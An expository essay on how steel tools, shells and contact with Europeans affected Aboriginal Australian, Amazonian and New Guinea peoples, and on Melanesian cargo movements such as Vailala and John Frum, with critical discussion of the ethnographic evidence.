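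People needed no new myth to explain the Christian God, because they thought they already knew him as Poonchr, a figure in their own stories who lived in a world above the sky and sometimes came down on a magic rope. Men often called him "Poonchr-God", and one old man said he had met him and described him as large and black. Scholars call this syncretism, the joining of beliefs or rites from two traditions into one practice.

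The mixture could lead to conclusions that would have surprised a missionary. One person told Taylor that parents should not fight over their unmarried children's love affairs, because God had made people's genitals and given them to the children, not the parents. This idea comes from an episode in which Poonchr makes genitals for the women of the sky-world, though it sounds like a muddled memory of Adam and Eve.

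People felt no need for their own myths about most foreign things. When Taylor asked where the wild pig's sacred place was, a man told him there must be one somewhere and it probably belonged to a white man. When alcohol caused trouble, people said, "We don't have the story for that thing." By "story" they meant the myth that explains a thing and how to use it properly.

In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and suspected that the tall buildings came from story too. Taylor kept telling him that people had built them. When they drove across an enormous steel bridge, the friend asked its name. It was the Story Bridge, named after a Mr J. D. Story. "It must have grown up like a mangrove, I reckon," the friend said, and the rest of Brisbane did not puzzle him.

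### What did end

Sharp's forecast was more accurate about ceremonies. Edward River held its last big initiation in 1946, eight years after the mission opened. People also gave up the rites meant to keep food animals and plants plentiful, since most of their food now came from a store. The missionaries stopped some other customs, such as leaving dead bodies exposed on poles until they decayed.

Parts of the initiation ceremonies survived in a new rite, which arose more from a change in housing than from steel axes. By custom, people closed off the place where someone had died. In the early years of the mission, they could abandon the dead person's thatched hut and build another. After a cyclone destroyed the village in 1964, the government put up permanent houses, which people could not leave empty. So they developed the "house opening", after which another family can move in. Dancers in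 the style of the Torres Strait Islands lead a procession to the house, and relatives rush inside to weep and bang on the walls. After a feast, men perform scenes from the myths, including dances that had once belonged to initiation.

By Taylor's last visit, heavy drinking was widespread, and he also listed rape, theft, the neglect of children and old people, and fights that often ended in killings. He wrote that tradition had no remedy for these problems. He did not go into their causes, and nothing in his account connects them with steel axes. Sharp had expected loss of faith and personal misery to come together, but people at Edward River suffered much of that misery while keeping their faith, so the survival of a people's beliefs is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

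The residents' old idea of legitimate authority also made it hard for them to run the settlement themselves. In the 1930s, Sharp noticed that when a white overseer put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes, the men who ranked below him worked while those who ranked above him slept. Forty years later, Taylor found the same difficulty in the settlement's work gangs and on its council. People at Edward River accepted orders from white staff, who were outside the kinship system, but not from neighbours who had no right under kinship to command them. The government said it wanted residents to take over the running of the settlement, but they still needed white managers because they held to this idea of authority.

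### Why Sharp was wrong

Taylor traces the mistake to Sharp's list of totems for a single clan, Freshwater/Rain, which had about forty people. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for it, including anus, shame and marriage as well as birds and fish. Few of these belonged to any other clan. If the other 25 clans had lists as long, the Yir Yoront would have had around 5,000 totems, enough to cover nearly everything they knew. Sharp thought the system had to break because one that already explained everything would have no room for Europeans and their possessions.

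Taylor could not find lists nearly that long. The Freshwater/Rain clan, whose totems Sharp listed, may have been unusual, or people may have forgotten many totems in the intervening 35 years, which would make Sharp partly right. Taylor could not tell which, because he did not collect a new list from that clan.

Taylor himself thinks that totems are labels for events in myth that happened at particular places, and that owning them justifies a clan's claim to its land. Such beliefs don't have to account for every object. If white people had their own stories for their own goods, nobody at Edward River had to invent one for the steel axe. Taylor admits that he has little evidence for this last point, mostly remarks like the ones about pigs and alcohol. But Sharp's story of the canoe supports him. The Yir Yoront had already decided that a neighbour's canoe came from the neighbour's ancestors,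 and the same reasoning would cover an axe from a white man's ancestors. However, they refused the canoe and took the axe, so their beliefs about where things came from did not determine what they were willing to use.

Taylor also reinterprets the anxiety that Sharp saw. He thinks people were worried about getting a steady supply of European goods and solved the problem by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission at Edward River. They had been asking for one after an earlier attempt failed. This explanation is simpler than Sharp's, although Taylor was reconstructing people's motives thirty years after the event.

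An important limit of Taylor's test is that few of the people at Edward River were Yir Yoront. Most belonged to neighbouring groups, chiefly the Kuuk Thaayorre, whom Sharp had also studied, or to groups from further north. Most of the Yir Yoront who had still been living in the bush had moved to Kowanyama, the older Mitchell River mission, about 65 kilometres to the south. Taylor chose Edward River because it was smaller and less mixed. He argues, fairly, that Sharp used "Yir Yoront" as a convenient name for several similar groups and meant his prediction to apply to all of them. Edward River is therefore good evidence against the theory that such a belief system must collapse when foreign goods arrive in large quantities. It is much weaker evidence about the Yir Yoront themselves, who had spent longer near a mission and might have changed more.

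### Axes for the Siriono

The Yir Yoront replaced stone axes with steel ones, but the Siriono of eastern Bolivia had no stone tools. They lived by hunting, fishing and a little farming, and used wooden poles to dig and prise. The American ethnographer Allan Holmberg, who wrote about them in *Adventures in Culture Change* (1954), lived with a group of them, gave out steel axes and observed the effects.

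According to Métraux, the Siriono were very fond of palm hearts, but with a pole a man could cut out only one a day, hardly enough for himself. With an axe he could get half a dozen, and on the first evening the whole camp had plenty to eat. Within a year the people with axes had cleared plots and grown more than they could use. At first they tried to eat it all and made themselves ill. Then they began to exchange the surplus for game caught by families without axes. Métraux describes this as the birth of trade among people who had not known it. They also wandered less, built houses faster and gladly took any chickens offered to them.

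With steel axes, the Siriono could also open up the hollow trees where bees nested. They made mead from the honey, so they now had far more to drink. When they were drunk, old grudges came out, along with a new one, because some people had axes and others did not. People without axes used the drinking parties to insult and even beat those who had them. In the end, families were on bad terms and the group lost its unity.

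The food and mead came from the axes themselves and would probably have followed however Holmberg had distributed them, but the jealousy came from how he distributed them. Métraux calls the work "a controlled experiment", but he mentions no comparison group without axes, and Holmberg was living among the people whose quarrels he recorded.

The Tupari of western Brazil told another ethnographer nearly the opposite story. They said axes had made people get on better, because everyone could now feed a family and nobody was jealous about food. They too held more feasts. But they had earned their axes by collecting rubber for hire, and they brought home diseases that killed a large part of the population. As with the old men on Cape York, much of the harm came from what people had to do to get the axes.

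Steel may have changed Amazonian life so much that later visitors mistook a new way of living for an ancient one. Colchester (1984), in *Rethinking Stone Age Economics*, argues that the Yanoama, a people of the northern Amazon, depended more on wild food, moved more often and worked harder before they had steel tools and new crops. His account of the earlier period is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with what the Siriono did within a year of getting axes.

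### Iron and the Jesuits

People in South America wanted iron badly enough to fight for it. The Chokleng of southern Brazil told a government agent how they first found it. Some hunters came across a path through the forest where someone had cut the branches instead of twisting or breaking them. They followed it to a camp of strange hairy men, killed them all and took their axes and knives. They thought the tools had supernatural powers, but jealous Chokleng still wounded or killed the new owners, and neighbouring peoples soon attacked the Chokleng for the same reason.

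Stories like this support the anthropologist Ferguson's wider argument that contact with the West is the most general cause of the known warfare in Amazonia. Some raids that look like an old custom may have been fights over Western goods.

Iron could also draw people to missions peacefully. Métraux asks why a few Jesuit priests with no soldiers could settle peoples who had fought off every other European. From the Jesuits' letters, he concludes that iron was among the most important of several reasons. The priests travelled with axes and knives, described in one account as "small gifts that serve to bait the hook of faith". They built forges at their missions, and people came from more than two hundred leagues away to have tools made or mended. Chantre y Herrera, the historian of the Jesuit missions on the upper Amazon, wrote that divine reason seldom drew anyone to them, and that "we can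 do nothing without the axes which we distribute." This is strong evidence because the Jesuits usually credited Providence.

The Jesuits were much more careful with iron than the Anglicans on Cape York. One advised a colleague to be sparing, in case people came to think iron grew in the fields. Controlling the supply gave the Jesuits power over their converts, and Métraux says fear of losing the forge restrained people who wanted to rebel. The Piro, on the Ucayali River in Peru, killed their missionary, Father Ricketer, only when they were sure they could work his forge without him. The nearby Conibo wanted to control the supply of tools themselves, and threatened to kill their missionary if he kept giving tools to other people.

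The desire for iron explains why people moved to the missions better than it explains what they believed there. Many must have learned prayers and had their children baptised, and those children grew up among Christians, but wanting an axe gave no one a reason to think the prayers were true. Similarly, if Taylor is right that people at Edward River invited the Anglicans to secure a supply of goods, they had less reason to go to church after the government took over the settlement in 1967, which may explain the empty pews. They continued to bring their babies for baptism, which resembled their own custom of splashing newcomers with water from a local well or lagoon.

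## The New Guinea Highlands from 1930: strangers, shells and steel

The Anglicans on Cape York and the Jesuits in South America handed out iron in person. In one part of the New Guinea Highlands, people got steel axes by trading with their neighbours, and hardly any Europeans arrived for the next twelve years. Other highlanders met the newcomers face to face, and some later described the meeting on film.

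About a million people lived in the valleys of New Guinea's mountainous interior, where they grew sweet potatoes, kept pigs and used tools of stone and wood. As late as the 1920s, outsiders thought the mountains were too steep for anyone to live there, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reckoning*. In May 1930 two gold prospectors, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, crossed the Bismarck Range with fifteen carriers and found fenced gardens planted in straight rows. They followed a river they expected to turn back north, but six weeks later it brought them out on the opposite coast. In 1933 Leahy went further west with his brother Dan and a government officer, James Taylor. The Leahys found gold near what is now the city of Mount Hagen and built an airstrip there.

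### Diaries, film and memory

Michael Leahy took a film camera with him. Fifty years later, his son gave the footage to Robin Anderson, who was making a documentary with her husband, Bob Connolly. There were two hours of it, according to Australian Screen's *First Contact*, a curator's page about the documentary. Anderson and Connolly retraced the route and interviewed highlanders who had seen the strangers arrive. "We have the Aztecs on Cortez," Connolly told friends. They also interviewed the two surviving Leahy brothers.

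Historians of Hawaii and Mexico have nothing comparable. For the 1930 journey, historians can also compare what highlanders remembered with what the prospectors wrote at the time. Willis (1969), in *An Epic Journey*, used Leahy's and Dwyer's diaries and interviewed witnesses from three peoples along the route in December 1968. The diaries and the interviews often support each other. Both confirm, for example, that highlanders rubbed the strangers, though Leahy did not know why. He noted that people kept rubbing his legs, and thought they might be checking for paint. People of the Kamano language group told Willis that they had rubbed the strangers with a leaf, then cooked the leaf with pork and eaten it to protect themselves.

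Elsewhere the two accounts conflict. Men of the Yagaria, the next people on the route, remembered feeling only affection for the visitors and wanting to carry their packs. Leahy complained in his diary that he could hardly get any food there, and Dwyer wrote in his of a large party of men who "did nearly everything but shoot". The Yagaria account comes from two men who had been about fifteen at the time. People may also have improved some stories in hindsight. The Kamano credited a local seer with predicting that the white men would bring gigantic flying foxes, which turned out to be aeroplanes. The highlanders in the documentary were speaking after half a century of colonial rule and its aftermath, and the film-makers chose which of them to show. Even accounts of Anderson's more recent search disagree about whether she received seven cans of film or eleven.

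### Ancestors, lightning and a giant

An old man in the documentary recalled people saying that the strangers must be ancestors from the place of the dead, because the dead turned white and came back as spirits. Others near Mount Hagen thought the strangers might be lightning come to earth. When the Leahys played a gramophone and told people to dance, the dancers believed their ancestors were inside it, according to Australia's National Film and Sound Archive.

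The peoples Willis studied each explained the strangers through their existing beliefs, and disagreed even among themselves. Some Kamano thought Leahy and Dwyer were spirits, and others thought they had come from the sky. The two men had arrived from the direction of the Markham River, and the Kamano land of the dead lay beyond it. The Yagaria thought they were ancestors, partly because they smiled and shook hands as if they already knew everyone. Dwyer seemed to prove it when he took out his false teeth, since teeth drop out only from a dead man's skull.

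The visit terrified the Mikaru, further south. They had a story about Souw, an immortal white-skinned giant who could change his skin like a snake, and who might return to punish them because some Mikaru had once shamed him. The visitors were large and white, and they could take off their clothes. After they left, people agreed that they had gone to the horizon to cut down the trees that held up the sky. This was easier to believe because the Mikaru had seen the visitors' steel axes cut through saplings with a single blow, and had kept the chips as relics. But steel did not give them the idea, and skin, clothes, dogs, false teeth and the direction of arrival all did at least as much as tools to persuade people that the visitors were not ordinary men.

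The Mikaru obeyed the strangers because they took them for Souw. They gave up their pigs to appease the strangers and were surprised to be paid. The Yagaria took the strangers for ancestors and worried that they might want their houses back.

### How people tested the idea

After the party had moved on, Kamano crowds searched its campsites and examined the food scraps, paper and empty tins. The most convincing evidence that the visitors were human was their faeces, which were just like the Kamano's own. The seer who foretold the flying foxes had not needed such proof to say that the visitors were ordinary men and that more would follow. A quarrelsome man called Nuguruhente wanted to kill the visitors for their axes. When his village held him back, he sat on one of the visitors' tomahawks, edged away with it underneath him and ran off. His plan to kill them does not prove that he thought they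 were human, because the Kamano believed that ghosts could be attacked too.

The Siane, who live west of the town of Goroka, ran a longer test of whether the strangers were ordinary men. *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea*, a thesis by the anthropologist Salisbury-Rowswell (1957) based on a year's fieldwork in 1952 and 1953, describes what happened. When Leahy's party crossed Siane land in February 1933, people shouted that these were men possessed by spirits, and led pigs after them. They believed that anything a spirit touched would become valuable, and that if the spirits accepted one pig, its offspring would thrive. A few bold men collected tin lids and scraps of paper and hid them in the men's houses, where they blew the sacred flutes and killed pigs, expecting the lids and paper to turn into shells. After some weeks nothing had happened, and they concluded that the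 visitors were men. When the expedition came back in August, a line of yelling warriors advanced on it, and the Europeans fired over their heads.

Leahy had feared something like this in 1930, when he thought the party would be safe only if it moved on before the astonishment wore off. Among the northern Siane, it lasted six months at most. The Yagaria kept their idea about the first two visitors for years, until a white woman came to the area and they decided that the visitors had been men after all. Because the prospectors soon left and did not come back, the Yagaria had little to test the idea against, which is probably why it lasted so long. Their absence also meant that its survival had few consequences.

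### Guns, pigs and women

The strangers shot pigs to show people what a rifle could do, and they also shot people. "My father had his head blown to pieces," one man said in the documentary, and pointed out where others had died. Dan Leahy insisted that the highlanders would otherwise have killed the prospectors and all their carriers. Two of the armed guards recalled that Michael Leahy had told them not to shoot unless a spear or arrow hit one of the party, and then to shoot to kill. But Pat Fiske says in notes on the film that highlanders also died when they tried to steal things, so the guards either broke that rule or did not apply it to thieves.

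Fear of guns outlasted the belief in spirits and did more to establish the newcomers' authority. The old man who had recalled the talk of ancestors said that men had answered to nobody before the strangers arrived, but "when they told us to work, we worked."

People also wanted to trade. They sold the Leahys food and pigs for shells and steel axes, and they sold them young women for sex. Fiske reports that several of these women talked about it on film with humour and blamed nobody. Their accounts are poor evidence of how much choice they had, since their own people had arranged the sales. Michael Leahy fathered several children and left their mothers to raise them.

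Some highlanders wanted shells more than steel. In 1930, a man near Siane country refused to trade a pig for a steel axe but eagerly accepted a strip of small shells. The Kamano preferred steel because they could already get shells through their old trade routes. Both choices were sensible, since shells came from the coast and grew scarcer further inland, and a man needed them to pay for a marriage or make peace.

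### The Ankave, whose rites continued

Contact did not always lead to much change. The Ankave, who numbered fewer than a thousand at the time of the early patrols, live in three valleys well to the south-east of the Leahys' main routes. A government patrol reached them in 1937–38 and fought with people in the area, and both sides suffered casualties. The next patrol came in 1951, and officials were still "contacting" the Ankave in the early 1970s. During long fieldwork that began in 1987, Bonnemère and Lemonnier found that the Ankave still initiated boys, strictly observed food taboos, feared invisible cannibal witches and drove away the ghosts of the recent dead, as they report in *A Measure of Violence*. By then the Ankave had steel tools, and their young men had been going to work on plantations since the late 1960s. A missionary lived in one of the valleys from 1980 to 1992.

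A patrol also reached the Baruya, a related people, in 1951, and by 1961 they had an airstrip, a government post and a German pastor. Machines for shelling coffee beans were common among the Baruya in 1978, whereas in 2002 the Ankave were still cracking their beans between stones or with their teeth.

Remoteness explains part of the difference, but some equally remote valleys nearby did get missions and airstrips. Bonnemère and Lemonnier suggest that the violence of the early meetings put the Ankave off the outside world. This may be true, though the Leahys also killed people, and coffee later became a major business around Mount Hagen. Christianity also had little to offer the Ankave, because they traced the origin of humanity to male initiation and thought the dead were dangerous unless someone chased them away. Steel tools gave them no reason to doubt either belief.

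### Three kinds of goods

The Siane had almost the opposite experience to the Ankave, because goods reached them in quantity without the officials. Europeans occasionally crossed the northern edge of Siane country after 1933, but did not enter the main part again until 1945. Meanwhile, peoples near the airstrips and a Lutheran mission passed steel axes and shells on to the Siane through trade and marriage payments.

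Salisbury-Rowswell found that the Siane divided goods into three classes, and that each had its own use:

- "Things of no account" were mainly everyday food. People shared them within the clan as help, without keeping count.
- "Little somethings" were luxuries, such as salt and pandanus nuts. Friends and relatives in different clans gave them to each other, and expected roughly equal gifts in return.
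- "Somethings" were valuables, such as shells, plumes and pigs. One clan presented them to another in public, at weddings and peacemakings, and both sides kept a strict account.

People did not normally exchange goods of one class for goods of another. If a man had given a shell for food, his neighbours would have thought him mad or bewitched. Clans gave valuables to obtain wives, and a man gained influence from valuables only by giving them away. A leader, or "big man", contributed to many people's payments and so received a large share when payments came in.

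### Boom years

With a steel axe, a man could clear a garden in about a third of the time it took with a stone one. The Siane did not use the time saved to grow much more food. Salisbury-Rowswell estimated that men's subsistence work fell from about 80 per cent of their time when they used stone to 50 per cent in 1953, while the share they spent on ceremonial exchange and related public business rose from about 5 per cent to 18. He thought that women's work, which included weeding gardens and feeding pigs, had not changed because their tools had not.

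As shells became more plentiful, the price of a marriage rose. A typical bride-price before 1933 was two or three pieces of pearl shell, a headband of cowries, some plumes and at least one pig. Clans close to the Europeans could offer more, so women and pigs moved towards them. Clans further out ran short of both and demanded higher payments. Salisbury-Rowswell pictured the inflation spreading outwards by a few miles a year. In 1953 men from the north-east still came hoping to buy a pig for a single axe, and left disappointed. Siane men tried the same twenty miles to the south-west, often successfully.

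Inflation made the big men more powerful. A young man could once repay much of his marriage debt with the pigs his wife raised. Now a few pigs were worth little compared with the shells that established leaders exchanged. These leaders also received the first steel axes, as valuables. Each needed only one, so their clansmen borrowed the rest. Soon every man had an axe, and axes lost most of their ceremonial use.

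Steel weakened the standing of senior men among the Yir Yoront, where a mission gave axes to anyone who came. Among the Siane, axes arrived through exchanges that leaders already dominated, and strengthened those leaders. The effect on rank therefore seems to have depended on who received the axes first.

Men probably also spent some of their spare time fighting. Salisbury-Rowswell counted three large wars between 1938 and 1945 in which villages burned and clans went into exile. He had heard of only four village burnings from the previous 25 years, though he did not claim his list was complete.

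### How good are the figures?

Salisbury-Rowswell measured only how men spent their time with steel tools, by recording what a sample of them did in one village over three months. He worked out the stone-age figures from what people told him. They said that clearing and fencing a garden had taken three or four times as long with stone axes. If it had taken only twice as long, steel would have saved between a third and a half as much time on this work as he thought. He assigned the time left over to ceremonies and crafts, so the 5 per cent figure was calculated by subtraction rather than observed.

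The figures for women are even less reliable, because he did not fully check how they spent their time in 1953 either. He also thought people were probably raising more pigs to meet the demand for feasts. Since women looked after the pigs, their work may well have increased.

The later figures also reflect the effects of eight years of direct contact. Men in 1953 spent 17 per cent of their time on government work, mission services and football, which is more than half the time steel had apparently saved them. The 18 per cent for ceremonial exchange includes about 4 per cent on court cases. Nobody knows how men divided their time in 1944, when they had steel axes but had not yet had direct contact.

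The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Salisbury-Rowswell could compare the Siane with related groups to the south who still used stone tools, and Leahy's account from 1930 confirms that shells were scarce inland and that most were old and broken. But Hughes, who interviewed people across a large part of the central highlands for *New Guinea Stone Age Trade* (1977), found that trade had already changed a good deal within living memory before Europeans arrived, so the period before 1933 was not a stable baseline. The growth in the number of shells surprised him most. Some of the Siane inflation may therefore have continued a trend already under way.

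### Steel or shells?

The Siane are probably the closest these histories come to a test of how goods affect a society without the people who make them. They had no resident missionaries or officials during those twelve years, and Salisbury-Rowswell mentions no epidemic before the dysentery of 1944–45. They were not completely isolated, since a few Siane visited the wartime base at Goroka and came home with cigarettes and stories.

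A bigger difficulty is that steel and shells arrived together. Steel saved time, but the inflation came mainly from shells, which are not advanced tools. Europeans had more of them because they could bring them up from the coast. Shells alone would probably still have raised bride-prices and benefited the big men, while with only steel, men would have had more time for ceremonies but fewer valuables to give away at them. Technology in the narrow sense therefore explains the spare time better than it explains the rise of the big men.

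Salisbury-Rowswell concluded that the Siane had settled on new values before Europeans arrived in person. By "values" he mostly meant what particular goods were worth. A leather belt was a valuable in about 1943 but only a luxury ten years later, and necklaces of dogs' teeth had dropped out of use. His evidence for the date is thin, because he saw the new standards only in 1953 and thought they had become fixed not long before. The purposes of valuables had changed much less. People still used them to marry, make peace and gain influence, and still helped their clansmen without keeping count.

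What people wanted changed faster once a European lived nearby. Salisbury-Rowswell was the only source of European goods in more than 200 square miles, and he recorded what people took in return for food and work. According to his book *From Stone to Steel* (1962), published under the name Salisbury, valuables made up 58 per cent of the goods taken by the groups with the least previous contact. The groups with the most contact took 24 per cent as valuables, and more luxuries, soap and cash. The clan beside his house moved from the first pattern to something like the second within a few months. Men who had worked on the coast changed first and others followed, so people seem to have been copying men they knew as well as satisfying their original demand for shells.

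Salisbury-Rowswell thought gradual change had spared the Siane the turmoil he saw among some of their neighbours. In 1947 a prophet to the south had people pile stones in a house and told them the stones would turn into shells. Siane men went to look and came home laughing at how stupid it was, perhaps simply because they remembered the tin lids.

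## Cargo movements in Melanesia

The prophet who had people pile up stones in 1947 was one of many in Melanesia, the islands that stretch from New Guinea to Fiji. Lindstrom (2018), in *Cargo cults*, cites a count of 185 similar movements. Scholars call them cargo movements, or "cargo cults". *Kago* is Pidgin English for goods or supplies. A prophet often led the movements, and followers expected goods and a new order to come through ritual or moral renewal.

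Many Melanesians held that nobody grew rich through work alone. A good crop needed both labour and the help of spirits or ancestors, and new ideas came from spirits too. Then Europeans arrived with far more goods than anyone had seen. Nobody saw them make their axes or tinned meat, which came by ship already finished. The Europeans also seemed to do little work, while the people who laboured on their plantations received very little. Followers of the cargo movements concluded that Europeans knew how to win the ancestors' help and were keeping the method to themselves. Some prophets taught that an ancestor had sailed to America, Europe or Australia and learned the secret there. Others said that the ancestors were already sending goods to their descendants, and that Europeans stole them on the way.

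People at Edward River in Australia were content to let white people's stories explain white people's goods, but the Melanesian prophets thought the goods were partly theirs.

### The Gulf of Papua, 1919

The best-known early movement began in August or September 1919 on the Gulf of Papua, which Australia governed. People in the coastal villages shook, moaned and spoke a mixture of Pidgin and meaningless syllables that they called "Djaman", or German. One local name for this was "Head-he-go-round", but officials called it "the Vailala Madness", after a nearby river.

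Most of what is known about the Vailala Madness comes from Francis Edgar Williams, the government anthropologist. He arrived in 1922, after the excitement had peaked, and published his report a year later. Kohn's *A Text in Its Context* examines how his job and training shaped what he wrote.

Williams traced the movement to a man called Evara, though the local magistrate named someone else. People were told that a steamer would bring their dead relatives, along with tobacco, calico, axes, knives and food. Early on, some also expected rifles so they could overthrow the whites. People believed, as some highlanders later did, that the dead would return with white skin, and they often mistook white men for the dead.

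Villagers laid out feasts for the dead and sat at tables covered with flowers, in imitation of Australian tea parties. They also marched and drilled. Leaders received messages from the dead through flagpoles and in special houses called "offices". Williams once saw a young man, furious that visitors had entered a building without consulting him, stamp round a flagpole shouting "What's-a-matter?" and "Come on boy!" Williams noticed that such phrases sounded like plantation talk, the sort of thing an overseer shouts at labourers.

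Followers had to change their habits too. According to the dictionary entry *Vailala Madness*, they abandoned their gardens and trade, observed Sundays, kept clean and stopped wearing ornaments. They also gave up the initiation of boys and destroyed the objects used in it. When Williams asked why, most people said only that the movement's leaders had told them to. Some mentioned the missionaries, or said they had too much work to do for white men.

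Williams thought the loss of the ceremonies was a disaster, and he compared a society to a watch that stops when someone removes one wheel. Sharp later made much the same mistake when he called Yir Yoront culture brittle. By 1934 Williams had corrected himself, because he could see that the societies of the Gulf were largely intact. Some of the old ceremonies had reappeared by 1931, and the steamer was becoming a legend.

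It is unclear how the government responded to the movement. Tabani's *Archiving a Prophecy* describes a policy of leaving it alone, but Kohn cites Glynn Cochrane, another historian of the movement, who wrote that officials had jailed its leaders. Williams mentions no arrests in his 1934 article, but he worked for the government, so the omission is weak evidence that there were none.

### Yali and the Madang coast

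Around Madang, on the north coast of New Guinea, people tried one theory of European wealth after another. Lawrence's *Road belong cargo* (1964), whose title is Pidgin for "the way to the cargo", traces these theories through five phases between 1871 and 1950. For a time, many people thought that Christian worship was the way to get the cargo. They joined the missions, and when no goods came, they suspected the missionaries of holding back part of the ritual.

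The best-known leader was Yali Singina, from the Rai Coast east of Madang. During the Second World War he served with Australian forces, including the coastwatchers, who reported Japanese movements from remote posts. He came home wanting to develop the area through cooperation, and at first the administration supported him. Lawrence calls Yali's stay in Port Moresby, the capital, from August to December 1947 "the point of no return". There he learned that the government would not provide the better life he thought Australian officers had promised in return for his people's help in the war. He also learned that many Europeans did not believe the story of Adam and Eve. He decided that the missionaries had deceived his people, and he went back to the old gods.

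Yali's followers kept Tuesday as their holy day, and "flower girls" decorated ritual tables. Lindstrom quotes the anthropologist Elfriede Hermann on the central rite, in which Yali had sex with these women. Followers then collected the fluids in a bottle adorned with flowers and hoped the ancestors would make money appear at the bottom.

The Australian administration jailed Yali. He later stood for the colonial House of Assembly and lost, but his son James won election to Papua New Guinea's national parliament several times. A church that grew out of the movement still exists.

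Mambu, an earlier prophet further west along the coast, had worked on a plantation and converted to Catholicism. In the 1930s he announced that ancestors inside the volcano on Manam Island were preparing cargo, and that nobody would need to pay the head tax. His followers built sheds for the goods near cemeteries, stopped tending their crops, put on European clothes and went through a new baptism. The authorities jailed him for six months. He disappeared during the war, but new leaders were still spreading his message when the anthropologist Kenelm Burridge came to the area in the 1950s.

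### John Frum before the Americans

The John Frum movement on Tanna, an island in the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu), is especially informative because it began before large quantities of foreign goods arrived. Britain and France governed the New Hebrides together, but on Tanna the Presbyterian mission had more influence than either. About two-thirds of the islanders had converted. The mission opposed dancing, polygamy and kava, a mild psychoactive that men drank to commune with their ancestors. Its court once sentenced a non-Christian to several months in prison for boarding a European ship. *John Frum Movement in Tanna* (Guiart, 1952) reports that very few islanders could read, and that people complained the mission taught them only to "pray, pray, pray and sing, sing, sing".

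In 1940 men began to gather at night at Green Point, in the south-west of Tanna, to hear a figure who wore white trousers and a veil, spoke in a strange voice and called himself John Frum. According to Lindstrom's *Cult and Culture* (1981), he first told people to work together and obey the government and the missionaries. The message soon became much more radical. Tanna would become flat and join the neighbouring islands, nobody would grow old or fall ill, and the whites would leave. John Frum would provide houses, food and clothes, run his own school, pay salaries to chiefs and teachers, and issue coins with a picture of a coconut tree.

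To prepare for the new age, people had to leave the churches, drink kava, dance and get rid of their European money. The new age could not begin while a single threepence remained on the island. Some people threw their coins into the sea, and others went to the stores and spent gold sovereigns they had hoarded.

In Guiart's account, followers threw their money away because they thought Europeans would have no reason to stay once the money was gone. They were boycotting both the traders and the mission. The boycott of the mission worked at once, and on 11 May 1941 only a handful of more than 3,000 Presbyterians went to church.

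James Nicol, the British district agent, arrested the leaders and deported them to Port Vila, the capital. One of them, Manehevi, had apparently played the part of John Frum. Nicol had him tied to a tree outside his office for 24 hours to prove that he was only a man, but the islanders simply decided that Manehevi wasn't John Frum.

### After March 1942

The first mention of America in the John Frum movement is in a letter that Joe Nalpin, a Tannese policeman in Port Vila, sent home in September 1941. He wrote that John Frum would send his son to America to fetch "the king". On 17 March 1942 an American fleet sailed into Vila harbour. Lindstrom considers Nalpin's prediction a guess that happened to be right. The bases that followed held more than 100,000 servicemen, in a country of fewer than 60,000 islanders. The Tannese now laughed at the people in Vila who had mocked their ideas as wild.

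Almost every man on Tanna worked at the bases for at least three months. The pay was only about 25 cents a day, because the French did not want to raise the cost of plantation labour after the war. But the Americans fed and housed the workers, and some gave them clothes, pots and cigarettes. Older men later said the Americans' wealth, machines and generosity had impressed them. The British and French residents had little to compare with this. Lindstrom thinks the movement's followers now became more interested in goods but still wanted to be rid of colonial rule.

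In October 1943 a man called Neloiag declared himself king of America and Tanna, and had villagers clear a plateau for American planes to land on. The government sent 45 soldiers, who arrested 56 people. An American officer, Major Patten, told the crowd that his country had no plans to land there. The troops then fired machine guns and rifles at one of Neloiag's notice boards. The authorities declared Neloiag insane and later confined him in an asylum in New Caledonia.

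The arrests continued until 1956 and came to more than 140. In 1947 fourteen people went on trial for pulling the price tickets off goods in a store, and three of them received five years in prison. Tabani found that officials wrote thousands of secret pages about the movement and told Europeans not to discuss it with islanders.

Banishing the leaders helped to spread their ideas. Some lived in exile on Malekula, and the movement spread from there to Ambrym. Villagers on Ambrym paid their debts, threw their remaining money into the sea and kept watch at night for a white steamer from America. When the *Polynésien*, an ordinary cargo ship newly painted white, arrived and unloaded, the village chief asked the local priest whether he was quite sure the goods were for him.

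In 1956 the government stopped treating the movement as subversive. On 15 February 1957, the movement's leaders raised two red flags in front of about 2,000 people at Sulphur Bay, in eastern Tanna. They said the flags came from the Americans, though other islanders said one of the leaders had stolen them from a fuel dump.

### Why the movements arose

The American anthropologist Anthony Wallace offered the most general theory in 1956. He classed cargo movements as revitalization movements, in which members of a society under stress make a deliberate, organised effort to build a more satisfying culture. He described five stages, which can overlap:

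1. In a steady state, customary ways of coping work for most people.
2. More and more individuals come under stress that those customs cannot relieve.
3. The culture becomes distorted as people react in piecemeal and often harmful ways.
4. A new picture of the world, usually a prophet's, wins followers, who organise and change how they live.
5. If the change relieves the stress, it becomes routine and a new steady state begins.

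The movement on the Vailala seems to fit this scheme well, but Kohn explains that this proves little because Williams recorded almost nothing about people's states of mind. Nobody can tell whether they were under growing stress before 1919. Theodore Schwartz, who studied a similar movement in the Admiralty Islands, used the same evidence to argue that contact with Europeans was enough to start such a movement, because it showed people how little they had in comparison. He also thought that people were imitating symptoms of illness rather than suffering from them. Since Williams's short report supports several rival theories, it probably isn't detailed enough to test any of them.

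Peter Worsley's *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957) presents the movements as an early form of anticolonial politics. Melanesians lived in small, often mutually hostile groups, and a prophet could unite them because his message came from outside any one clan. This explanation fits Tanna well, where Nicol himself wrote in 1941 that the whole affair amounted to the slogan "Tanna for the Tannese". Gregory and Gregory, in *John Frum*, go further and see strategic planning behind the movement. A former Adventist teacher also told Guiart that an unconverted chief had started it to test the mission's strength. The case is weaker for the Vailala movement, because it rests largely on a few signs of hostility, such as the hope for rifles, that Worsley picked out of Williams's account.

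Lawrence put more weight on local religion. If people already believed that wealth required the help of spirits and that the world could change suddenly, a prophet with a new ritual offered them something familiar. Local religion explains the form of the movements better than their timing, since it existed long before the Europeans came.

Burridge, who studied Mambu's movement, thought people mainly wanted moral equality. Australians mostly treated them as children or animals, and money had become a new standard of personal worth that few of them could meet. In societies where men earned respect by exchanging wealth, having nothing to offer a European in return was humiliating. Cargo would let them deal with Europeans as equals. Burridge called this the creation of a "new man".

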